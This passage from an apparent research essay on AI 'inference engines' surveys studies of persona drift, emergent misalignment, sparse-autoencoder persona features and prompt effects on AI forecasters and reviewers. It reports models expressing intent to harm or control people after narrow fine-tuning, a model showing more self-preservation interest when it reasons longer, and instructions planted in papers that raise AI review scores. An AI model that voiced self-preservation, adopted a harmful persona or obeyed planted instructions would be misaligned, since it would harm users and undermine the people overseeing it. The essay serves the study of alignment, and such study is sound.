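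The paper also gives an informal demonstration in which a version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by naming the author as "an AI writer". When the request for an author came at the start of the article, the model gave the name Sophia. The paper notes that this model had already been trained further as an assistant, which might have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

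The imitation becomes dangerous if the imagined AI is deceptive. A predictor only has to model the possibility of a hostile AI and predict what that AI would write. It can do this without being superintelligent or having seen any text by a superintelligence. The paper compares this to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what such an AI would write, and whose advice nobody should trust.

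One proposed remedy is to describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This can backfire if the disaster is too improbable. If the model gives a 1 per cent probability to a hostile superintelligence that already exists and can fake any evidence, and 0.1 per cent to the disaster, the description is more likely to be fake than true, so it makes an AI author more probable. Another remedy is to remove AI-generated text from the training data, but some would probably get through, and a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. Some sources already contain a considerable amount of AI-generated text. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an estimate that language models may have substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the review text at four AI conferences.

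The most modest remedy is to ask only for what a human might have written. This would seriously limit an inference engine, because one reason to build an Explainer is to find explanations that people have missed. Rewarding a text model for unusually good hypotheses has the same effect as requesting them, since it shifts probability towards whoever is most likely to write them. The risk is lower for a component that only judges statements, provided it actually estimates whether they are true, because it doesn't need to predict who would have written a good answer. This argument is theoretical, and the paper did not test it on an inference engine.

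### What prompts do to forecasters and judges

Researchers have tested prompts on forecasting and judging models. These are used for the same task as an inference engine, but most are chat models given suitable instructions. None of the experiments below used a posterior sampler.

Expert personas hardly affect forecast accuracy. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four language models 100 questions under 38 prompts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A prompt to act as an expert forecaster changed the score by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from chance. It did make the forecasts bolder, with an average distance from 50 per cent of 17.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the plain question.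 A request to reason step by step had almost the same effect, so the expert character may not have been the cause. Asking for Bayesian reasoning produced the boldest forecasts and worsened the Brier score by 0.03.

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave GPT-4o 2,368 personas and had each one answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The average error was almost the same with and without a persona, and the personas hardly disagreed with one another. Their forecasts of current-year inflation had a typical standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the human experts. But the researchers had removed every persona with an opinion, such as a critic of central banks, and these were the personas most likely to give different forecasts. They mention earlier work in which personas with political leanings produced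 partisan forecasts of inflation.

The effect varies among models used as judges. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small language models whether answers to test questions were correct, and added instructions to be strict, lenient, concerned with safety and so on. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Length of response | No persona | Worst of six personas |
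|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10 tokens | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| Phi-4 | 10 tokens | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 tokens | 86.8 | 76.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10 tokens | 88.2 | 86.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | up to 8,192 tokens | 87.6 | 75.7 |

The lenient persona made Llama a worse judge, and the strict one did the same to Phi-4-mini when it reasoned at length. The resistance of the two strongest judges is encouraging, but these judges were given the correct answer. A guardrail that has to estimate an uncertain harm has no correct answer to check against, so a persona's attitude might affect its judgment more.

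Cues about other people can affect answers more than roles do. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a conservative cue moved six models' answers to opinion questions about thirteen times as far as the most influential of three politically neutral personas did. The cue may call up a character who wants to please. The effect might be smaller on questions of fact, which leave less room to please.

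*BASIL* (2025) uses a test that would suit an inference engine. It asks a model for a posterior probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's opinion, and then with the user's own. It measures how far the probability moves and whether it moves away from the answer Bayes' rule gives. *Pander Score* (2026) measures such changes in log odds, which is important for a guardrail, whose probabilities may be close to zero or one. A change from 0.50 to 0.55 is 0.2 in log odds, while a change from 0.95 to 0.99 is 1.65.

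The way a text is presented can also affect how a model judges it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), instructions planted in a paper can modestly raise its score. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that planted text only mildly affected one reviewing system, possibly because the system's final stage never receives the instruction. An inference engine could use the same arrangement, with one component reading the raw evidence and another assigning the probability.

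The largest effects come from false evidence, with no instruction or persona involved. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed five frontier models one invented news article. The article reversed 74 to 82 per cent of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, while a genuine article in the same position did so about a third as often. A perfectly Bayesian forecaster would also change its forecast after reading a convincing report it could not check, so this result is not evidence of a character.

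In Zhang and Stadie's second experiment, the models read two invented articles that argued for opposite outcomes. They gave a confident forecast in one direction instead of becoming less certain, and swapping the order of the articles could reverse the forecast. This is harder to excuse than the first result, because the order of the evidence makes no difference under Bayes' rule. Zhang and Stadie also found that invented articles hardly changed average accuracy, because the planted claim sometimes turned out to be right. So a persona that leaves a forecaster's average accuracy unchanged may still have changed individual forecasts.

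A persona might change only the words a model produces, not its internal estimate of what is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play historical figures. They used a *probe*, a simple statistical readout of internal activity, to score how strongly the models represented various statements as true. A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but its representation of truth changed little. Still, falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than similar falsehoods the character would have rejected.

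*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found much larger shifts. When a model worked through a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, its internal representations of factual truth flipped back and forth with the role it was playing. The subject may explain part of the difference, since a model has better grounds for a view on the luminiferous ether than on its own consciousness. If so, an engine that took its probabilities from internal activity would resist characters best on settled questions, where people have little need for it.

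### An instruction as a record that someone wrote it

Bengio and colleagues have a reply that does not require the characters to disappear. Their Predictor would learn from relabelled data in which most text appears as a *communication act*, a record that someone wrote certain words at a certain time and place. The Predictor would then treat an instruction or a declared goal as an observation to explain, like a wet lawn, rather than as something to act on.

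The mixture of characters makes the difference precise. A text model that reads a prompt x and answers a question about y in effect computes

Σ P(i | x) · Pᵢ(y | x),

where the second factor is what character i would say. The Predictor should instead compute

Σ P(i | x) · P(y is true | i wrote x).

Both sums use the same probabilities for who wrote the prompt. These determine whose opinion the engine repeats in the first sum and how strongly the prompt counts as evidence in the second. After twenty sentences of promotion, the text model gives 0.90. The Predictor assigns the same high probability to a promoter having written the prompt, but its answer stays near 0.20, or goes lower if promoters mostly push poor shares.

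An attempt to influence a guardrail could even backfire. Suppose a proposed action has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, and people with harmful plans are three times as likely as others to add a note asking for leniency. The note raises the odds of harm from 1 : 19 to 3 : 19, or a probability of about 14 per cent.

This seems right for the ideal Predictor, since nothing in the second sum lets a character's goals affect the answer. The difficulty is getting a real network to compute that sum. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the relabelling but no finished algorithm, and something would also have to relabel each new prompt correctly.

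The network must then use the labels, which ordinary language models may not do. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave forecasters built on small open models five false articles per question and varied only the publisher's name. The articles moved the average probability by 0.215 under the names of major news agencies, 0.214 under those of common outlets and 0.212 under obscure names. These models had not been trained on relabelled text, so the result is not evidence against a Predictor that learns from such text from the start. It does suggest that attaching a source to each passage would achieve little in an engine built from a pretrained model, unless fine-tuning also trained the engine to take the source into account.

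## How much of the pretrained characters survives fine-tuning?

A perfect sampler from a text model's posterior would keep every character, but real fine-tuning is never perfect. It could erase the network's mechanisms for producing characters, so that the network can no longer write as the stock promoter. It could leave those mechanisms intact but unused, because the new task doesn't require them. Or it could reuse them for the new task, in which case training on that task may also change which character appears in other contexts.

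Researchers cannot tell from a model's output whether fine-tuning has erased a character or left it unused, because the character is absent either way. To find out, they must train the model further or alter its internal activity. One common way to alter it is *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to that activity while the model writes.

| Test | Erased | Unused | Reused |
|---|---|---|---|
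| Train briefly on the character's kind of text | Returns slowly, as if new | Returns within a few steps | Returns quickly, or never left |
| Steer with the activity linked to the character | Nothing coherent | Character appears | Character appears |
| Block that activity while training on the new task | Task learned as usual | Task learned as usual | Task learned badly, or without its side effects |

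### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied much simpler abilities than playing a character, in networks small enough to inspect (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*). One network could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training strings, the new letter occurred a fixed number of times more than the old one, so the network could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

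*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* reports that fine-tuning usually adds a small adjustment, called a *wrapper*, and rarely changes the ability underneath. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour. A probe could still read the old answer from the network's activity, and further training on some of the original data revived the ability within a few steps. A language model trained on simple stories gave similar results. Characters are much less clearly defined than the abilities tested, such as counting, but an engine that never produces one in testing could still be only a few training steps away from doing so.

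In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of why old behaviour returns. They treat a language model as a program that compresses text, because better prediction allows shorter encoding. In their theorem, when developers add a small new dataset, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model loses its fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

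In the experiments, further fine-tuning made aligned models quickly lose the behaviour they had learned in alignment, and the decline slowed once the models were close to their pretraining distribution. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. The theorem assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, whereas real training takes them in order and the latest data can have an outsized influence. Still, if the pattern holds for an inference engine, a routine update could partly undo any changes its original fine-tuning made to the characters.

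### A narrow lesson that changes a broad character

The best-known evidence about characters comes from *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of malicious answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

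The mixture of characters offers an explanation. Someone who adds flaws to a stranger's code without mentioning them is more likely to be malicious, while someone who writes flawed code for a security class is probably a teacher. Fine-tuning on the code would then act like a very long prompt, making the characters most likely to have written it more probable. Nadaf contrasts this with another possibility, that the parameter changes that help the model write flawed code also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

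In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the characters inside the model. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any area, but not on correct ones, made it broadly misaligned, meaning it expressed an intent to harm or control people or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini, although a reward is just a number, with no malicious text to copy. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

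To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into features (2.1 million here), each active on only a few kinds of text. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then compared feature activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other strong features represented sarcasm.

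A model fine-tuned on insecure code returned to almost normal after 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each step. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Such fast changes in both directions fit the view that fine-tuning changes how much weight the model gives to characters it already had. They are hard to explain if training has to build or destroy a character.

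### Do other models show the same thing?

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. It strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, and weakened those for refusal and for the assistant's identity. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than any of the fine-tuning produced. Only a fifth of the promising features caused any misalignment when used for steering, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

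They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The features may come from the villains in the pretraining text, but the form or wording of the training examples also matters. Changing the pretraining text may not do much to prevent this misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining data, including one with filtered text and one with extra alignment-related text, all became misaligned after each of three narrow fine-tunes.

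Nadaf provides the most direct evidence of reuse, from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences before any harmful fine-tuning, then blocked or added activity along them.

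| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona directions blocked throughout | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions blocked throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

When the directions were blocked only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, so by then the behaviour either could arise in other ways or was harder to suppress. Editing the weights after training failed altogether.

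The blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice. We would expect this from reuse, but Nadaf warns that the same scoring scale measured both outcomes, so the second result adds little to the first. The experiment used only one model, which was already post-trained, so it can't show that the directions date from pretraining. Nadaf's fine-tunes on code also didn't reproduce Betley and colleagues' finding in GPT-4o that presenting the code as educational reduced misalignment; the educational version produced at least as much as the plain version.

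### One evil character, or something messier?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea that narrow fine-tuning swaps the assistant for a villain. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the harmful training data in the model's internal activity. Closer prompts tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. When they instead used a prompt to make the original model act evil, the correlation varied widely between models and averaged close to zero. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a pretrained model's activity on a question could help predict how aligned its answer would be after narrow fine-tuning.

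These results are strong evidence against a complete switch of character. They are still compatible with a mixture of characters, because the weight of each character depends on the prompt, and fine-tuning could easily raise the villain's weight most on prompts like those in the training data. It is harder for a mixture to explain why the internal direction for misalignment differs between datasets. When Li, Dai and colleagues found the direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

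The fine-tuned models also differ in how they describe themselves. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned AI every time but also gave many harmful answers, so their character, if they have one, isn't always coherent.

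Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, provide the best evidence that fine-tuning can partly erase the machinery for simulating characters. They had four models play 100 characters and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. They measured consistency as the inverse of the typical spread between repeated answers. After fine-tuning on insecure code, consistency fell by 75 per cent on average, meaning the spread grew roughly fourfold. The characters also became cruder. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 73 per cent afterwards. None of the four models showed a detectable loss of general knowledge, so they had not simply become worse at everything.

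The control result is more relevant to an inference engine. Fine-tuning on *secure* code reduced consistency by 60 per cent, so harmless training caused most of the loss. It seems that even a harmless narrow task can make the characters a model plays less consistent without removing its ability to play them. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on good medical advice at a much lower learning rate reduced consistency by only 26 per cent, which suggests that the amount and intensity of training matter.

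### What narrow training leaves behind

Models that learn from thousands of very similar examples may be a special case. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including several with emergent misalignment. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When they used it to steer a model trained on risky financial advice, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with advice on high-growth stocks. An AI agent that could see the traces identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for the best agent that could only chat with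 them.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every example concerns finance, the network can lower its loss by representing finance all the time. When they removed the trace, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly eliminated the traces, although it sometimes made it harder for the models to learn what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Broad training as a chatbot left few traces or none.

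This fits poorly with the theory of Ji and colleagues, in which the largest dataset should dominate, because a small, recent dataset affected the model's activity on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues also warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for broadly trained ones, which weakens any general conclusion from emergent misalignment. A sampler trained only on flight bookings would probably resemble the narrow models, but one trained on a wide range of questions might not.

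### A base model or a post-trained one?

Developers also have to choose which model to fine-tune. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with assistants made from them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistants were worse at predicting text from all nine collections tested, even collections of chatbot conversations. They still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection. So the loss is at least not trivial to reverse, whereas Jain and colleagues saw quick recoveries in their small networks.

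The assistants concentrated their probability on a narrow range of text. When writing, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed well below 0.7. About a quarter of an assistant's answers to the same prompt shared at least one passage roughly a sentence long. Li, Shi and colleagues argue that an agent benefits from reducing its own uncertainty because it has to know roughly what it will do next to carry out a long task, whereas a predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty in the text. They expect some trade-off between acting and predicting in a model of fixed capacity, however it is trained.

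LawZero cites this work to support its claim that reinforcement learning strengthens implicit agency. The experiments measured prediction and repetition, so they are good evidence that assistants are worse predictors but only indirect evidence that assistants have more goals. The models are also old, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds.

If a sampler's prior comes from the starting model, variety lost in post-training is also lost from the sampler's answers. Suppose post-training cut the sprinkler's prior in the wet lawn example from 0.10 to 0.0001 and shared the difference between the other hypotheses in proportion. The sprinkler's posterior would fall from 0.17 to about 0.0002, and even a perfectly trained sampler would almost never mention it. The loss matters less when the correct probabilities come from outside the language model,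 as with the Bayesian program for booking flights.

A base model avoids this problem but brings a wider range of characters, including some that post-training would have made rarer. Developers who use one would probably give up little protection, at least against this kind of failure. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. With reinforcement learning, however, the version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one. Developers can't rely on the assistant character to survive either, since narrow fine-tuning weakened the assistant's features in the models that Vetter and colleagues studied. On balance, this favours starting from a base model, mainly because its probabilities are more useful for the task.

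### From chat models to posterior samplers

No one appears to have directly tested how training on a posterior affects a model's characters. Researchers who trained samplers measured accuracy, diversity or beliefs, while those who measured characters fine-tuned chat models on examples or rewards unrelated to a posterior. Applying the character results to samplers means allowing for at least three differences.

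The training data is probably the most important factor. In emergent misalignment the training answers are harmful, and the model seems to treat them as evidence about their author. A sampler's training data would normally be harmless, but many of its hypotheses would be false by design, because a correct sampler also produces the less likely explanations. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared once 25 to 75 per cent of the training answers were bad, with the threshold depending on the subject. Those answers were presented as good advice, however, whereas a hypothesis labelled as one of several possibilities is not deceptive. The security-course result in GPT-4o suggests that such a label could make a large difference, but Nadaf could not reproduce the result in a smaller model, so the label can't be relied on.

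Output format matters too. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misaligned answers to ordinary questions fell by about half on average. Training an engine to return only probabilities might therefore have little effect on the characters in its free text. The characters could still affect the probabilities, though. When Costa and Vicente asked for a single digit at the start of each answer, the digits still differed between characters. But their questions were about moral attitudes, on which characters can be expected to differ, rather than facts.

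Hu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves most weights fixed, so a sampler made this way probably still contains most of the pretrained characters. Most experiments on emergent misalignment in open models also used LoRA. In those experiments the characters became stronger, weaker or less consistent, but none showed that the characters had gone. A much longer and broader training run might remove more of them. Li, Shi and colleagues found lasting losses in assistants, which makes this plausible, but the assistants lost predictive skill rather than any particular character.

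A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could train copies of one base model as a posterior sampler and as an ordinary question-answerer, then give both the questionnaire that Costa and Vicente used and measure how quickly each relearns a character. Blocking Nadaf's persona directions during the sampler's training would show whether the new task depends on them. The answer might depend on what the engine is explaining. Explaining why a manager falsified an invoice requires some idea of what the manager wanted, whereas explaining a wet lawn requires no model of a person. An engine may therefore get better at explaining people's actions by using its characters more.

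## Do long chains of hypotheses drift into a character's voice?

A model's own output can call up a character, just as a prompt can, because the model conditions each new sentence on the text before it. In a long generation, the model has written much of that text itself. If an engine explaining a fall in a share price happens to write one sentence that sounds like the stock promoter, the next sentence is a little more likely to sound the same. In *persona drift*, the text gradually comes to express a different character over a long generation.

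Along with the text so far, the model stores the internal activity it computed for earlier tokens and uses it when writing later ones. *Where is the Mind?*, a 2026 paper on persona directions in language models, reports a small experiment supporting the idea that a persona persists through a conversation because of this stored activity.

This feedback explains why a character lasts, but not why characters would become more common as a text gets longer. Suppose the promoter has a weight of 0.001 and writes an excited sentence half the time, while everyone else does so a quarter of the time. An excited sentence doubles the promoter's odds, and a sober one cuts them by a third. If the model samples exactly from this mixture, the promoter's weight, averaged over many generations, stays at 0.001 however long the text runs. About one generation in a thousand ends up entirely in the promoter's voice,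 and in the rest the promoter's weight falls toward zero.

Drift therefore needs another cause. Characters in the training text sometimes change partway through, as when a novel's loyal butler turns out to be the murderer, and a model trained on such text will reproduce these changes. The model's probabilities may also be slightly wrong in one direction, so that small errors add up over hundreds of sentences.

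### A two-state example

A simple way to study both causes is to say that a text is either in character or out of it. Let a be the chance per sentence of entering the character and b the chance per sentence of leaving it. Among generations that start out of character, the share in character after n sentences is

a/(a + b) · [1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ].

The table uses a = 0.001.

| Sentences | In character, no return | In character, 0.01 chance of return |
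|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 9.1% |

If the model cannot leave a character's voice, even a very rare switch into it eventually affects almost every generation. If it can, the share of generations in character settles at a/(a + b), here about 9 per cent. That share somewhat understates the problem, because 63 per cent of generations have been in character at some point in the first 1,000 sentences. Each visit lasts about 100 sentences, and any hypothesis the model writes during it stays in the chain afterwards.

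### The Waluigi effect

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Nardo argued that some changes of character are hard to undo. The effect is named after Waluigi, the mean-spirited rival of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo claims that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, partly because rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them and stories pair heroes with their opposites. Also, once a character has been specified in detail, which takes a lot of information, specifying its opposite takes very little more.

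Nardo then conjectures that the reversed characters are *attractors*, meaning that over a long conversation the model tends to switch to one and not switch back. Nardo argues that a polite line doesn't rule out a rude character, who may be pretending, but one rude line permanently rules out a truly polite character, who would never be rude. As evidence, Nardo points to conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again.

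For an exact predictor, the conjecture is wrong about how often this happens. Suppose a character who is always polite and an impostor who is polite half the time start with equal weights. Each polite line doubles the odds in favour of the polite character, which reach 1,024 to 1 after ten lines. The chance that a rude line ever appears is 50 per cent, the impostor's starting weight.

A limited memory makes a rude line inevitable. If the model can consider only the last ten lines, the impostor's weight never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a rude line will eventually appear, after about 2,050 lines on average. But the limited memory also makes the change reversible. An impostor who is still polite half the time will write ten polite lines in a row after a similar wait, and the last rude line will then be out of the model's memory. Over a long conversation, the memory contains a rude line about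 half the time. The change is permanent only if the impostor stops pretending once exposed. Villains in fiction may usually behave this way, but it is an extra assumption.

### The Assistant Axis

The most detailed measurements of drift come from chat models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost. They then averaged each model's internal activity for every role it played convincingly. The roles differed mainly along one direction, with consultants, evaluators and analysts towards one end, near the model's ordinary assistant character, and bards, hermits and ghosts towards the other. They defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activity minus that of the other roles. The roles had almost the same arrangement in the base version of Gemma, so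 training as an assistant probably didn't create this structure.

The researchers then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another AI playing the user. All three models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The messages that caused this shift asked the model to reflect on itself, describe its experiences or write in a particular voice, or confided something painful. In a separate test, models that a role had moved further from the assistant were more likely to comply with a harmful request on the next turn (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered, as the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

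These results count against a one-way change. The latest user message alone explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, which leaves less to be explained by its earlier positions. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading. Qwen moved far from the assistant persona, then came back as the user asked for ordinary explanations. It had answered the earlier unethical requests every time, but after coming back, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

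Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by *activation capping*, which sets a floor on the model's activity along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activity in one layer, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the amount of activity along it and τ is the floor. If v has length one, the floor is 5 and the current amount is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the assistant's direction. If the amount is already above the floor, the formula changes nothing. Applying it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with a floor near the assistant's typical value, reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful persona by nearly 60 per cent. Overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not decline.

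An inference engine would mostly do bounded technical work, which kept these models close to the assistant persona, and in Gemma "forecaster" was one of the roles nearest the assistant. I therefore expect less drift from an engine explaining wet lawns than from a chatbot comforting a lonely user. But a chain of hypotheses has no user to bring the model back with a practical question, and Lu and colleagues did not test models that reason at length. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that switching between the assistant and a role may partly use the same internal features as switching between the assistant and a story, so a chain that starts to read like a story could be more likely to drift than a list.

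### Does drift build up with length?

A model's usual assistant manner may not last through a long session. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real work sessions with AI agents, mostly programming. They copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. On one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from the usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3. Typically, a model named a favourite language instead of denying any preference.

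Across all the sessions, the shift was present at the first measurement and then weakened slightly. The two-state example would produce this pattern if the text entered and left the character's voice often. With a 0.05 chance of entering and a 0.5 chance of leaving, the long-run share is again 9 per cent, but the text reaches it within about five sentences. The size of the effect is uncertain, because five AI judges disagreed about whether the average shift was in the expected direction. The researchers also compared the 23 models on a session that came from Claude, so the other models were continuing Claude's text rather than their own.

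A conversation between two copies of one model is a closer match for a model that reads its own hypotheses. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Conversations between copies of the same model began alike and ended in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. They also cite Anthropic's report that over 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with few words. These attractors look more like exaggerations of a model's usual manner than like its opposite. An engine that reads its own output for a long time might therefore become a caricature of itself, which would be a problem even if it never took on a villain's voice.

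### Voices within reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, which is the closest widely used equivalent to a chain of hypotheses. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with those of similar models without reasoning training, on 8,262 problems. An AI judge checked the traces for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by its answer or a disagreement between two views. After allowing for length, shifts of perspective were 21 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in its counterpart, and 38 points more common in QwQ-32B. In one chemistry problem, the judge identified five voices, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions.

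These voices can appear without anyone asking for them. Kim and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct answers and a fixed format. As accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, questions and disagreements became more common. By step 120 the judge found two personas, one methodical and one that worked by trial and error. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in another model, its accuracy on the same kind of puzzle rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. An engine trained to find chains that lead to correct answers, as in FlowRL, could easily develop similar voices.

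It is doubtful that the voices are characters in any strong sense. The judge was good at counting speakers in transcripts of human debates with the names removed, but those debates had real speakers, and one author who writes "Wait, that can't be right" could look like two. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked inside four models for directions matching eight reasoning personas, such as an interpreter, an explorer and an arbiter. The interpreter's direction was strongest at the start of a trace and the arbiter's at the end. However, these directions did not clearly outperform random ones at predicting whether the answer was right. Steering with them raised accuracy in three models and cut it from 53.0 to 38.5 per cent in the fourth. Herrmann and colleagues warn against reading the directions as separate agents. The voices also seem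 to have no goal except solving the problem, so they are weak evidence that long reasoning brings out a character with goals in the world.

Other results suggest that longer reasoning doesn't always move a model away from its usual character. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned longer. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning hid a change that harmful fine-tuning had caused. Without reasoning, a 9-billion-parameter model's answers about self-interest had shifted by 23 percentage points, but after 256 tokens of its own reasoning, the shift was only 5 points. With meaningless filler of the same length, the shift was 15 points, so what the model wrote probably mattered as well as the delay.

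### A change of voice or a change of hypotheses

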